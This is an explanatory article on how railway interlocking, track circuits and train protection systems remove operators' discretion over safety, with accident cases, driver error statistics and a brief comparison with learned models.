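# Taking human judgement out of safety-critical control: how it is done, what justifies it, and why learned models are a different case

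## What it means to take people out of a control loop

In safety engineering, taking people out of a control loop means designing equipment so that an operator cannot give a dangerous command, or so that the equipment acts to prevent an accident whatever the operator does. Railway signalling is an old and clear example, and automatic shutdown of nuclear reactors and collision avoidance in aircraft work on related principles. The operator loses discretion, which is the power to choose, at the moment of operation, an action that the system would forbid or not take. Whether that loss makes anyone safer depends on how well the equipment does the job, and on how people could know that it does. Engineers have fairly settled ways of judging this for equipment that follows written rules, but much less settled ones for learned models, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data, which some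 engineers now want to use in similar roles.

### The loop at a junction

A control loop has three steps: sensing the state of something, deciding what to do about it, and acting. The action changes the state, and the steps repeat. In *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) trace the word "loop" to control engineering and describe control as sensing and responding to changes to reach a goal state.

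At a railway junction where two lines merge into one, movable rails called points connect one line or the other to the single track beyond. A signaller in a control room uses a display to see which stretches of track have trains on them, decides which train should go first, moves the points and changes a signal from red to green. The green signal gives that train a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated location. The driver has a separate loop of looking at the signal, judging speed and distance, and braking or carrying on. The signaller's loop takes minutes and the driver's takes seconds. Merat and colleagues describe car driving similarly, with steering and braking nested inside manoeuvres such as lane changes, and those nested inside the choice of route.

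These control loops do two different jobs. One is running the service, which includes keeping to the timetable, holding a steady speed and letting the express through ahead of the freight train. The other is keeping two trains from colliding at the points. *Railway applications* (2025), an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for urban lines, gives an example of each kind of control. Accelerating and braking to stay near a chosen speed is unrelated to safety, while applying the emergency brake when a train exceeds its speed limit is safety-related.

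Engineers call the latter kind of task a safety function. IEC (1997), in a draft of its general standard for safety equipment, tied every safety function to a specific hazardous event and to a safe state that the function must achieve or maintain. At the junction, the event is a collision at the points, and the safe state is both trains standing still. The task is small enough that equipment can do it without a timetable or information about which train matters more, and if a sensor breaks, both signals can stay red, with some delay to the trains. Equipment is fail-safe when its designers have made foreseeable faults lead to the safe state. Some machines, such as an aircraft in flight, have no such convenient state. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) cautions that some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling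 the equipment.

### Three ways to remove discretion

Equipment at the junction can make the dangerous command impossible. Once the signaller has cleared the signal on one line, trying to clear the signal on the other has no effect. Railways call this equipment interlocking, which IEC defines as a connection between the controls of points and signals that makes it impossible to put them in unsafe positions. The signaller still chooses the order of the trains and loses only the ability to send two trains to the points at once.

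Equipment can also override a person who errs. A red signal cannot stop a train if the driver fails to see it, so railways add train protection, which applies the brakes if the driver fails to obey a signal or speed limit. A simple form is the train stop, a device beside the rail that applies the brakes of any train that passes its signal at red. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* lists automatic train stops alongside the emergency shutdown systems of chemical plants. Both act only when something has gone wrong, so a fault in them can go unnoticed until they are needed.

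Equipment can also replace the person. On a driverless metro, the control system starts, runs and stops the train, and nobody watches for signals.

Replacing the person places the highest demands on the equipment. With interlocking or train protection, an accident usually requires both a human mistake and a fault in the equipment that should have caught it. Replacing the driver removes the driver's mistakes but leaves no driver to catch faults in the driving equipment. Automatic metros therefore keep train protection as a separate function that checks the automatic driving, much as it checks a human driver.

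### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe such arrangements by saying that a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. These phrases cause much confusion, partly because they have at least two meanings.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify a person's role by what would happen if the person did nothing. The person is in the loop if no decision can be made without their contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default but they can stop or change it. One influential scale of automation places "the computer acts if the human approves" only one level below "the computer acts unless the human vetoes it in time", but if the human doesn't respond, the computer acts only at the higher level.

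Merat and colleagues, writing about cars, instead define the terms by physical control and attention. A driver who steers and watches the road is in the loop, one who only watches is on the loop, and one who has stopped watching is out of the loop, even if still steering. A daydreaming driver in an ordinary car is therefore out of the loop by their definition but in it by Baum and Laux's, because the steering still depends on the driver.

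For a safety function, the causal question of whether a person can still change the outcome comes first, because attention is no help without that ability. At the junction, a signaller working through an interlocking is still a gate, since no train moves until the signaller acts. A driver under train protection is also still in the loop, and the equipment corrects the driver from outside it, a role that discussions of AI usually give to a human supervisor. A person leaves the loop only when equipment replaces the driver.

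Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, want writers to drop the loop metaphor for most AI decision systems, in which the decision does not routinely flow back to where the information came from. They complain that "human in the loop" reassures readers but leaves out what the person can see, when that person can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect. A railway does have a loop, because information arrives from sensors and instructions go out to points and brakes, but the same three questions apply to it.

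Metro engineers have a more concrete vocabulary, the grades of automation. The IEC defines a grade by how staff and system share responsibility for the basic functions of running a train. *Digital Train Control* (Milburn and Erskine, 2019) sets out grades 1 to 4 function by function. *Automated metros*, a guide from UITP, the international public transport association, also has a grade 0 for running on sight, like a tram in street traffic. The table below adds grade 0 to Milburn and Erskine's scheme.

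| Grade | Driving | Watching the track | Passengers getting on and off | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: on sight | Driver | Driver | Staff | Staff |
| 1: driver with train protection | Driver | Driver | Driver, guard or platform staff | Driver or guard |
| 2: automatic driving, driver in the cab | Automatic | Driver | Driver, guard or platform staff | Driver or guard |
| 3: driverless | Automatic | Automatic | Train attendant | Train attendant |
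| 4: unattended | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, control-centre staff, or both |

A real line can combine features from different rows of the table. Milburn and Erskine include one where platform doors automate boarding while a driver still watches the track. As the table shows, train protection already stops a grade 1 driver from running on past a red signal, even though IEC calls that grade "non-automated". The grades describe who does the work of running the train. They are a poor guide to how much discretion anyone still has over safety, because much of that discretion is removed at the bottom of the scale, while the driver is still in the cab.

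### Where the judgement goes

UITP describes automation as a transfer of responsibility for running trains from the driver to the train control system. This is a fair description of daily operation, but the control system contains only what people have put into it, so people have to supply the judgement that the driver used to exercise.

One such judgement is whether a train will stop in time at a red signal. A driver makes it from experience of the brakes and a look at the weather. Modern train protection relies instead on a safe braking model, which IEC defines as an analytical representation of how a train slows to a stop, allowing for a worst-case combination of influences and failures. People still have to decide which influences and failures to include. Under IEC's definition, the transport authority and the train manufacturer also agree on the rate at which the emergency brake slows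 the train. That figure depends on a broader judgement about how much risk to accept. IEC leaves the hazard and risk analysis for each line to the transport authority, which applies its own principles, and IEC's general safety standard defines tolerable risk by what society accepts in a given context.

So taking people out of the loop moves judgement from the operator in the moment to designers, rule-writers and maintainers. They decide once, in advance, how the system will treat every train that approaches the junction.

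Baum and Laux call control "anticipatory" when people set the limits of permitted action before a system runs and can revise them after seeing how it behaves. One of their examples is a car's emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, though a person may be able to adjust in advance how readily it triggers. They class a choice that nobody can revisit as plain design. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the human "in or on the loop" to a system's whole life, from requirements to governance. This recognises how much people matter, but if everyone who ever worked on a system is in its loop, the phrase no longer distinguishes a system that an operator can stop from one that nobody can.

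Designers have months to make decisions that a driver must make in seconds, and other people can check their work before any train runs. But designers have to imagine a situation that the driver can see. In her classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who try to eliminate an unreliable operator introduce errors of their own, and leave the operator with whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. She admitted that the evidence on designers' errors was thin, because people who had collected figures found them hard to interpret and were reluctant to publish them. Mistakes in preparation and maintenance are also among the problems that remain once automation has reduced operators' errors, according to Bickell's *Automation in railway control*, which reports a review by engineers at Lloyd's Register Rail.

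Bainbridge also acknowledged that when people can specify a decision fully, a computer makes it faster than a person and on more accurately specified criteria. She concluded that no operator can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The checking therefore has to be done earlier, as the judgement is.

A lot therefore depends on whether people can specify the decision. It is easy to write down "Never clear both signals towards the same points", but much harder to write a rule for which train should go first on a morning of cancellations and missed connections. Many railways still leave some of those decisions to a signaller.

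### Random and systematic failure

Moving judgement earlier also changes which mistakes matter most. If a relay, an electrically operated switch, wears out inside the junction's interlocking, that is a random failure, meaning one caused by wear or chance in a physical part. The IEC notes that parts degrade at different rates, so equipment with many components fails at predictable rates but unpredictable times.

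Suppose the engineer who listed the conflicting routes left out one pair. Even with every relay working, the equipment will clear both signals whenever a signaller asks for that pair. This is a systematic failure, which is caused by a mistake in specification, design, software or data and recurs whenever its trigger does. Replacing parts does not remove the cause. According to IEC, only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar does. Its examples of causes are human errors in specifying, designing, building, installing and operating the equipment. Mistakes by the people who took over the operator's judgement can therefore cause systematic failures.

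Either fault could produce a wrong-side failure, the railway term for a failure that makes the system permit something dangerous. But only the random kind is easy to estimate statistically. Engineers can estimate from records how often a type of relay wears out. They have no such records for a mistake nobody has noticed yet, and the IEC acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified".

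### Written rules and learned models

People often contrast "deterministic" systems with "probabilistic" ones. Milburn and Erskine make a similar distinction between automatic systems, which perform sequences of tasks from pre-defined rules and are mostly deterministic, and autonomous systems, which make their own decisions in real time, sometimes without reference to pre-defined instructions, and are mostly non-deterministic.

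Rule-based equipment carries risk too. Bell, an engineer at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a typical protection system in which a sensor detects the unsafe condition, programmed electronics respond, and a switch cuts the power to the machine. The design includes a self-check that can switch the machine off by a second path. The system still has some probability of failing when needed, because the self-check can catch certain faults on the output side but the system cannot withstand a failed input card. A learned model, meanwhile, can be entirely repeatable, since the same image can produce the same answer every time once training has ended and the model's internal numbers are fixed.

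Rule-based controllers and learned models differ mainly in how people specify their behaviour and how they come to know it. An engineer writes down what a rule-based controller will do, so a second engineer can read the rules for the junction, go through the routes and look for the missing pair. The developers of a learned model don't write down its behaviour in this way. They choose examples, a training procedure and a measure of success, then use test cases to estimate statistically how correct the resulting program will be on new inputs.

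Railways still have a reason to want such models for watching the track, a task that has its own column in the table. An open main line mostly can't be fenced off the way a metro can, and no one has managed to write rules that reliably pick out a person on the rails from the raw pixels of a camera image. Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, describes a specification for higher grades of automation that adds a perception component to emulate what the driver perceives. Milburn and Erskine expect the technology for autonomous trains to come largely from self-driving cars. If a learned model watches the track, judgement moves once more, this time to the people who pick the training examples and decide when the test results are good enough. Like the engineer at the junction, they can leave something out, perhaps a track worker in orange clothing crouching beside an orange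 wagon, but a colleague would have no list of rules in which to find the gap.

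## How interlocking makes a dangerous command impossible

Signalling engineers set out the rules for the junction in a control table, or interlocking table, which has one row for each route a train can take from one signal to the next. Suppose trains run in both directions on the single track. Signal 1 faces trains arriving on the north line, signal 2 faces trains arriving on the south line, and signal 3 stands on the single track and faces trains coming the other way. The points join the single track to the north line in their "normal" position and to the south line in their "reverse" position.

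| Route | Points | Track that must be clear | Routes excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: north line to single track | Normal | Points, single track | 2, 3N, 3S |
| 2: south line to single track | Reverse | Points, single track | 1, 3N, 3S |
| 3N: single track to north line | Normal | Points, north line | 1, 2, 3S |
| 3S: single track to south line | Reverse | Points, south line | 1, 2, 3N |

All four routes cross the same points, so each excludes the other three. A complete table would also have rows for the routes that enter the single track from its far end.

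Tables for real stations are longer but of the same kind. *Experience using Coloured Petri Nets to Model Railway Interlocking Tables* (Vanit-Anunchai, 2014) reproduces part of the table for Panthong, a station in Thailand. One route into the station needs a set of points in the normal position and eight clear stretches of track, and excludes six other routes. The table also serves as a legal agreement between the railway and its signalling contractor, so the two must agree in writing, before any train runs, which combinations the equipment will allow.

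That route also depends on points that the arriving train should never reach. The train is supposed to stop at a signal inside the station, but if the driver passed that signal at red, the train could hit another one departing. The table therefore locks the points beyond the signal in a position that makes the departing train's route unavailable. Engineers call this flank protection. It guards against drivers' mistakes, but only those the table's designers anticipated.

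### A request from start to finish

A passenger train is approaching our junction on the north line, and the signaller requests route 1. The interlocking checks the request against the first row of the table. No excluded route may be in use, the points must be already normal or free to move, and both stretches of track must be clear. If all these conditions hold, the interlocking reserves the route, drives the points to normal and locks them there. Detectors at the points must then confirm that the rails have moved all the way across, since points can stick halfway.

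Only then can the signal clear. Eriksson (2026), in *Why does it fail?*, gives four conditions for a green signal: the route is reserved, its points are in the right position, no train is on any part of it, and no other reserved route overlaps it. For signal 1 they come to:

> green = route 1 reserved AND points normal AND points clear of trains AND single track clear AND NOT (route 2, 3N or 3S reserved)
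>
> red = NOT green

Because of the second line, nobody has to command a red signal. If a detector loses contact with the points, or a wagon rolls onto the single track, one of the conditions for green becomes false and the signal turns red. Leaving a condition out of the first line is dangerous because its failure would not turn the signal red. Eriksson deleted one track check from a formula much like this one, and a checking program found that the signal could then show green towards an occupied track.

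Suppose the signaller now forgets the passenger train and requests route 2 to bring in a late freight train from the south. Route 1 already holds the points at normal, so the request fails and nothing moves. *Verification of Interlocking Systems Using Statistical Model Checking* (Cappart, Limbrée and colleagues, 2016) gives the computer instructions for a request at Braine l'Alleud, a Belgian station with 32 routes. The instructions list conditions and then actions, and if any condition fails, the computer carries out none of the actions. The programming language also makes the computer treat the whole request as one indivisible step (Taylor, Iliasov and colleagues, *Driving Efficiency & Resilience to Human Error*), so a second request can't come between the check and the lock. The request has no place for a reason, so a signaller who is certain that the freight train would get through in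 time can't use that to get the route set.

The signaller can still cancel route 1 in the ordinary way until the passenger train reaches the stretch of track before the signal. After that, the driver may have seen the green and be too close to stop, so the interlocking blocks the ordinary cancel command. This is called approach locking. At Panthong the signaller can give an emergency release command instead, but it takes effect only after four minutes, by which time the train should have either stopped or passed the signal.

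When the train passes signal 1 and reaches the points, the signal returns to red behind it. The points stay locked until the interlocking has registered these events in the right order: the track at the points becomes occupied, then clear, and the single track beyond becomes occupied. A momentary fault in one detector doesn't produce that sequence. At larger stations the interlocking can release a route in parts. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) describes a station with 14 routes where the interlocking releases each part, with its points, as soon as the train has cleared it. Once the points at our junction are unlocked, the freight train still has to wait, because the second row of the table also requires the single track to be clear.

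### Detecting a train

All of this works only if the interlocking has correct information about which track is clear. Many railways get that information from track circuits, which use the rails as wires.

William Robinson, an American engineer, installed an early version of the track circuit in Pennsylvania in 1870. An arriving train switched on a relay, which set the signal to danger. *William Robinson and the track circuit* recounts that he then noticed a flaw. If the battery died or a wire broke, the relay had no current and could not operate, so the signal would give a false "All Clear" when a train was there.

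In 1872 William Robinson reversed the logic of his earlier circuit. In the new closed circuit, a battery at one end of a stretch of track sends current along one rail, through a relay at the other end and back along the other rail. The current holds the relay up, and the signal can clear only while the relay is up. When a train arrives, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and give the current an easier path, so the relay drops and the signal goes to red. A broken wire, a dead battery and, in most cases, a broken rail have the same effect. The interlocking cannot distinguish these faults from a train, but safety does not depend on its doing so. *Dr William Robinson's Enduring Contribution to Railway Safety and Productivity* (Szacsvay, 2023) reports that the closed circuit, with minor improvements, became the basis of most signalling systems to the present day.

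Robinson's second circuit could break as easily as his first, but it was fail-safe because most of its faults held trains at a red signal. Railways call this kind of fault a right-side failure, as opposed to a wrong-side failure.

Fail-safe design makes wrong-side failures rare but does not eliminate them. Rust, sand or fallen leaves can insulate a train's wheels from the rails, so the relay stays raised even though a train is there. A relay can also jam in the raised position, so signalling relays have contacts made of materials that resist welding together. In 2009, a Washington metro train ran into another train that a faulty track circuit had failed to detect.

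A circuit in which current means "clear" is also safe only while no stray current can get in. In 1988, at Clapham Junction in London, an old wire that workers had left loose and uninsulated during resignalling touched other circuitry. A signal that should have been red let a driver proceed, and 35 people died in the collision. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) retells the case in *Wrong side failures of signalling* (2023) because similar failures kept happening despite the stricter design and testing rules that followed. At London Waterloo in 2017, test wiring left in place meant that the interlocking no longer controlled a set of points, and a passenger train ran into a stationary engineering train at low speed. RAIB concluded that, in the cases it reviewed, people had departed from procedures that would have prevented the events. The signallers and drivers at Clapham and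 Waterloo depended on installers and testers to do their work correctly.

### From levers to computers

The earliest interlockings were mechanical. Signallers worked points and signals with levers, which were linked so that pulling one physically blocked those that conflicted with it. Later engineers built the same logic from relays, wiring them so that current could reach a green lamp only if the contacts for every required condition were closed. Modern interlockings are computers. Cappart and colleagues divide what these computers contain into general software, which applies the railway's signalling principles, and data describing one station. Belgium has used the data format in their example since 1992.

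British law began to require interlocking when railways still used mechanical levers to control signals and points. On 12 June 1889, near Armagh in what is now Northern Ireland, a crowded excursion train stalled on a hill. The crew divided it, and the rear carriages rolled back down into the following train, killing about 80 people. Staff had sent the second train after a fixed time interval, with no way to know whether the first had cleared the line. Uncoupling the rear carriages had also disabled their continuous brake, which lets a driver brake every carriage in a train.

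The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* became law on 30 August, eleven weeks later. It gave the Board of Trade, a government department, power to order companies to install interlocking, after hearing their case and considering how much traffic they carried. The Board could also impose the block system, which allows only one train at a time into each section of line, and require passenger trains to have brakes "self-applying in the event of any failure in the continuity of its action". That wording put the fail-safe principle into law for brakes, 17 years after Robinson had applied it to track. Companies could borrow to pay for the work.

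Since then the signaller's part has shrunk. In a mechanical signal box, the signaller moved the points and signals, and the locking checked those actions. Taylor and colleagues point out that in a modern installation the signaller only requests a route, and the same equipment sets it and checks that it is safe, which they regard as a loss of independence. At Clapham the signaller had made no mistake, and a wiring fault alone was enough to authorise the train to proceed.

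The rules have also become harder for a second engineer to read. Taylor and colleagues used software to translate the instructions for route requests at one interlocking with 174 routes into 7,774 separate if-then steps, which they say are too many for a person to read. They therefore use a program that tries to prove that every step obeys the signalling principles.

### What the signaller still decides

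The signaller still decides the order of the trains and when to request each route. Interlocking keeps these decisions safe even when they are poor.

At our junction, a signaller could get stuck without breaking any rules. Suppose one train is on the north line at signal 1, waiting to enter the single track, while another is on the single track at signal 3, waiting to enter the north line. Route 1 needs the single track clear and route 3N needs the north line clear, so both signals stay red until somebody diverts a train or backs one up.

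Vanit-Anunchai met the same problem when he used a computer model to search the Panthong table for collisions. The model kept reaching what he calls safe deadlocks, in which no trains had collided but none could proceed. To reduce their number, he had to add waiting until a train is near before setting its route, and cancelling routes. Signallers normally do both, but the table doesn't mention them. Keeping traffic moving at Panthong therefore depended partly on signallers' practice that wasn't in the written rules.

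Cappart and colleagues require, separately from safety, that an interlocking be able to set every route eventually and release every part of it. An interlocking that showed only red signals would never authorise a collision, but it would be useless. Every extra condition in the table, and every fault that the equipment treats as a train, keeps signals at red a little more often. As a result, trains stand at red signals in front of empty track, and there is a four-minute wait when a signaller changes their mind at the wrong moment.

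### When people take over again

When a broken wire keeps a signal at red, a railway can't leave passengers waiting until the wire is repaired. It has procedures for degraded working, which means running trains while some of the normal equipment is out of use. The signaller gives the driver permission to pass the red signal and states how far the train may go, and the driver repeats the instructions and proceeds cautiously. A rule book governs this conversation, but people have to check things that the interlocking normally checks, such as the position of the points. They also have to do this when a train needs to make a movement that has no row in the table.

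RAIB's *Derailment at Denbigh Hall South Junction, near Bletchley, Buckinghamshire* (2026) describes a derailment in June 2025 that shows how this can go wrong. A train broke down at Bletchley station and would move only when driven from its other end. Its usual way out in that direction was blocked, so staff agreed to send it, without passengers, a short distance the wrong way along another line. No signalled route existed for this movement, and a signaller who had qualified less than a year before set the points by hand.

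One set of points was in the wrong position. It was a switch diamond, an unusual type with movable rails where two lines cross at a shallow angle. Trains cannot change lines at a switch diamond, but the signaller believed they could. The signaller also placed an electronic reminder on the points, which stopped anyone from moving them by accident and so held them in the unsafe position. The signaller discussed the path with two colleagues, one a shift manager with 27 years' experience, but none of their checks caught the error. The driver repeated the instructions correctly and passed the red signal with permission. Nobody in the cab noticed the position of the points, and the train derailed at 15 mph. None of the four staff aboard was hurt.

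The staff had been careful, and more than one person had looked at the problem. RAIB thought uneven knowledge of switch diamonds among the people involved was probably an underlying factor. The rule book did not cover this kind of movement, and RAIB's *Derailment at Denbigh Hall South Junction* (2026) notes that the signaller had broken the rules without meaning to. In normal working, nobody would have needed to understand the points that morning, because an engineer would have entered their correct position in the data long before.

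The accident shows an awkward consequence of fail-safe design. When a fault turns the signals red, the immediate danger passes, but someone then has to get the trains moving, often with less protection than usual and less practice than they have at ordinary work. One accident cannot show how often this kind of degraded working fails.

### Where stopping is safe

Interlocking suits railways more because of how trains run than because of the relays or software involved. A train can only move forwards or backwards along its line, so engineers can find most conflicts by looking for routes that share track. The information they need is also simple, since a stretch of track is either clear or not, and points are normal, reverse or somewhere in between. The 17 stretches of track and 12 points at Braine l'Alleud allow more than 500 million combinations, even counting only two conditions for each.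 But any one row of the table depends on only a few of those stretches and points, so an engineer can check it without considering the rest.

Railways also have a safe state that is easy to describe. A train standing at a red signal needs no steering or decisions, and it can usually stay there until somebody works out what is wrong. Designers can therefore make an interlocking respond to almost any doubt by setting signals to red, even when the cause is a fault they never thought of individually.

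An aircraft in flight cannot respond to a fault by stopping, as a train can at a red signal. Switching off its engines and controls would be disastrous, and the nearest runway may be hours away. Its essential systems have to keep working after something breaks, so designers rely on spare equipment.

Stopping can be the wrong response, even for a train. If a carriage catches fire in a tunnel, passengers may be much safer if the train runs on to a station or the open air, where they can get out and the smoke can disperse. A self-applying brake of the kind in the 1889 Act could stop the train in the tunnel if the fire damaged the brake pipe. Track circuits detect trains, not smoke, so an interlocking has no information that distinguishes this train from any other. Designers have to either foresee the fire and decide what should happen, or let someone on the train or in the control room decide.

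The train also has to be able to reach the safe state. In October 2024, two trains were due to pass each other at a loop on a single-track line near Talerddig in Wales, but one overshot the loop and hit the other head-on, and a passenger died (RAIB, *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig*, 2026). Investigators blamed excessive approach speed and a failure of the equipment that drops sand on the rails to help the wheels grip (*Failed sand equipment and excess speed caused fatal mid Wales train collision*, 2026).

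A stationary train is safe only if the next one stops too. On 19 June 2026, a fault in a train's warning system applied the brakes and stopped the train south of Bedford, England. Railnews' *Bedford crash train had passed red signal* (2026) reports the investigators' first findings. The track circuit showed the line as occupied, so the interlocking would have turned the signal behind the train red. The following train passed that signal and hit the stationary one at 49 mph, killing the driver and injuring more than 160 passengers. On those findings, the track circuit and the interlocking worked correctly, but an interlocking controls signals and points and cannot apply a train's brakes.

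## How often train drivers err, and how train protection overrides them

A red signal protects a stationary train only if the driver of the next train stops at it or equipment applies the brakes. British drivers pass about one in every 43,000 red signals they approach, according to a 2022 calculation by Harrison and colleagues that Hyatt and Mcculloch cite in *Human Factors in Accident and Incident Investigation and Reporting*. Railways call each such event a signal passed at danger, or SPAD. The term also covers a train that runs past the end of its movement authority on a line where drivers get their instructions on a screen in the cab.

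At that rate, a driver who met ten red signals a day, 220 days a year, would have a SPAD about once in 20 years. The *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25* from RSSB, the British rail industry's safety and standards body, gives a national total of 306 SPADs, up 6% on the year before. That rise of about 17 could easily be chance in a count of this size.

### Counting red signals

SPADs are fairly easy to count because each one leads to a report, but the red signals at which drivers stopped correctly are much harder to count. Railways have often divided SPADs by the distance trains run, but some trains meet many more red signals per mile than others. According to RSSB's *Signals Passed at Danger*, empty passenger trains meet over 4.5 times as many per mile as passenger trains in service, and freight trains meet 2.3 times as many. The other option was to estimate the number of red signals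 from small surveys of drivers, which may not represent the whole network.

Zhao, Stow and Harrison (2016), in *Improving the understanding of SPAD risks using red aspect approach data*, counted how often trains approach red signals, using data that Britain's signalling equipment already produces. Their program combines messages recording when each train moves from one stretch of track to the next with messages recording when each signal changes. It counts a red approach if the signal at the far end of a stretch is red when a train enters. It also checks that the signal went back to red within five minutes of the train passing, and discards records that don't fit the normal sequence.

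They ran the program on 137 million approaches to 9,386 signals over 420 days, and about 10% were to a red signal. As one of its checks, the team rode in drivers' cabs past 118 signals, and the program classified every approach correctly. It can't count SPADs, though. About 5 million records seemed to show a train passing a red signal, mainly because the timestamps were slightly wrong or the program had matched a train with a signal facing the other way.

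The program also can't distinguish a train that stopped at a red signal from one whose signal cleared while it was still approaching. This matters for the figure of 1 in 43,000, which, with about 300 SPADs a year, implies about 13 million red approaches a year. Zhao and colleagues found about 11 million a year at their 9,386 signals alone, and Britain has many more signals. The later calculation therefore probably used a stricter definition of a red approach, which makes the same drivers look less reliable than a looser one would.

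A national average is also a poor guide to any particular signal. Zhao and colleagues studied signal ET776 in Scotland, which trains had passed at danger in 2011 and again in 2014. It was hardly ever red when passenger trains approached, but it was red for nearly 80% of empty trains, because signallers were holding them there before sending them across to another line or into sidings.

### Estimating an error nobody has counted

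A human error probability is the number of errors in a task divided by the number of times people did it. For stopping at red signals it is 1/43,000, or about 0.000023, although the errors counted include some cases in which the driver braked properly but the train slid past the signal on slippery rails. The figure can't be compared directly with the tolerable hazard rates that engineers set for equipment, because those are usually per hour and this is per red signal.

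For most tasks nobody has counted either the errors or the opportunities, so analysts estimate the probability. A common method is HEART, the human error assessment and reduction technique, which Jeremy Williams devised in Britain in the 1980s. RSSB has a railway version called RARA, for railway action reliability assessment. The analyst picks the general type of task that best matches the one in question, and each type comes with a base rate for good conditions. Next, the analyst lists conditions that make an error more likely, such as time pressure or a poor view. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, *m*, and the analyst judges what proportion of its full effect, *p*, applies in this case:

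> error probability = base rate × [1 + p₁(m₁ − 1)] × [1 + p₂(m₂ − 1)] × …

Suppose the base error rate for stopping at a signal is 1 in 50,000. (All the numbers here are invented.) A bridge partly hides the signal. A poor view can multiply errors by up to 10, and the analyst judges that 20% of this effect applies, which gives 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8. Announcements also often distract drivers there. Distraction can multiply errors by up to 4, and the analyst judges that 50% of this effect applies, which gives 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. Together the two factors multiply the base rate by 2.8 × 2.5 = 7, to about 1 in 7,100.

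A second analyst who judged the poor view at 40% would get about 1 in 4,300. The method is useful because it makes people write down their assumptions, but its answer still depends heavily on judgement. It is probably better for deciding which condition to fix first than for estimating the true rate.

### Are drivers as reliable as they can be?

Harrison and colleagues compared their measured rate with RARA's probability for the same task and, according to Hyatt and Mcculloch, found that drivers were close to the limit of human performance. In its *Annual report of health and safety on Britain's railways 2023 to 2024*, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail regulator, also considered the industry to be "at the limit of human reliability". It expected no significant fall in SPADs until the industry settled on a common approach to train protection and speed supervision.

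That is a strong conclusion to draw from the comparison. If drivers do about as well as RARA predicts, they are about as reliable as one would expect people to be at a familiar task under those conditions, but better conditions might still help. RSSB finds that freight trains have the most SPADs per red signal approached and passenger trains the fewest, which it attributes partly to freight trains' weaker, slower brakes and to night work. A more careful claim is that training and vigilance won't achieve much more with today's signals, brakes and shifts. This still supports ORR's view that the next improvement has to come from equipment.

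Another objection is that SPAD figures count other people's mistakes as driver errors. After a collision at Purley, south of London, in 1989, the authorities prosecuted the driver who had passed the red signal. A court acquitted him years later, after new evidence showed four earlier SPADs at the same signal. Hyatt and Mcculloch conclude that something in the design of the infrastructure made errors more likely there. In 1999, 31 people died at Ladbroke Grove in west London after a train passed a red signal. Zhao and colleagues note that the inquiry found key failings in signalling design, signal visibility and driver training.

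SPAD figures also leave out accidents that drivers prevent. A count of approaches to red signals includes the 42,999 times drivers stop, but not the times they brake for a fallen tree or report a bump in the track before the next train reaches it.

These are good reasons not to treat 1 in 43,000 as a measure of how careful drivers are, or as enough evidence for removing them. They are much weaker objections to train protection, because it leaves the driver in the cab, still able to brake for the tree. It also works equally well whether the driver was daydreaming or couldn't see the signal behind a bridge. Railways should still move badly placed signals, which may be the cheaper fix where SPADs keep happening in one place.

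### A warning the driver can cancel

Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) leaves most decisions to the driver. British Railways adopted it widely after a train passed a red signal at Harrow and Wealdstone in 1952, causing a collision that killed 112 people. Magnets between the rails, a short distance before a signal, trigger a sound in the cab. The sound is a bell if the signal is green, and a horn if it is red or if it is yellow, which warns of a red signal ahead. When the horn sounds, the driver must press a button within a couple of seconds or the emergency brake comes on. If the driver presses it in time, a black and yellow disc stays on display as a reminder, and AWS takes no further action.

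This works well for a driver who has fainted or fallen asleep, but it is much less help to one who is awake and has misunderstood the situation, because the horn is the same for yellow and red signals. A driver following another train on a busy line may hear it at signal after signal. Nearly every time, the right response is to press the button and keep the train under control, so pressing it can easily become a habit.

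In 2015, a steam-hauled excursion train passed a red signal at Wootton Bassett in the west of England, without a collision. Activity in the cab had distracted the driver, who missed the previous signal. He may also have misunderstood the purpose of the Automatic Warning System (AWS) horn, and a misplaced sign for a temporary speed limit may have added to the confusion. Earlier, the crew had switched off AWS to get around an automatic brake application. This also disabled the locomotive's more modern protection system, which would otherwise have applied the brakes.

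### How far a train needs to stop

Equipment that overrides the driver has to act early enough, which means allowing for the train's stopping distance. Suppose a train is moving at speed *v* and there is a delay *t* before the brakes take hold. During the delay it travels *vt*. It then slows at a steady rate *a*, which takes a time of *v/a*. Its average speed while slowing is half of *v*, so it travels a further *v*²/2*a*. The total distance is:

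> d = vt + v²/2a

A train running at 160 km/h (44.4 m/s) travels 89 m in the 2 seconds before its brakes take hold, then 1,235 m while slowing to a stop at 0.8 m/s², for a total of about 1,320 m. Drivers often can't see that far, which is why railways put yellow signals before red ones.

Turning the formula round gives the highest speed from which a train can still stop in the distance it has left:

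> v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

| Distance to stopping point | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 1,320 m | 160 km/h |
| 1,000 m | 138 km/h |
| 500 m | 96 km/h |
| 200 m | 59 km/h |
| 50 m | 27 km/h |

Plotted on a graph, these speeds form a braking curve. At each point on the track, the curve shows the highest speed from which a train can still stop in time, if the assumptions are right.

The stopping distance depends most on the assumed deceleration. On a steady downhill slope of 1 in 100, gravity reduces the deceleration by about 0.1 m/s², and the stopping distance from 160 km/h rises to about 1,500 m. If wet leaves cut the deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the distance rises to more than 2,000 m.

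### Braking at selected places

Britain's Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) checks trains at a few points as they approach a red signal. Regulations from 1999 required it by the end of 2003, mainly at signals protecting junctions, where passing a red signal is most likely to lead to a collision. When the signal is red, transmitters on the track beside it switch on. If a train passes over them, onboard equipment applies the emergency brake, and pressing a button won't release it straight away.

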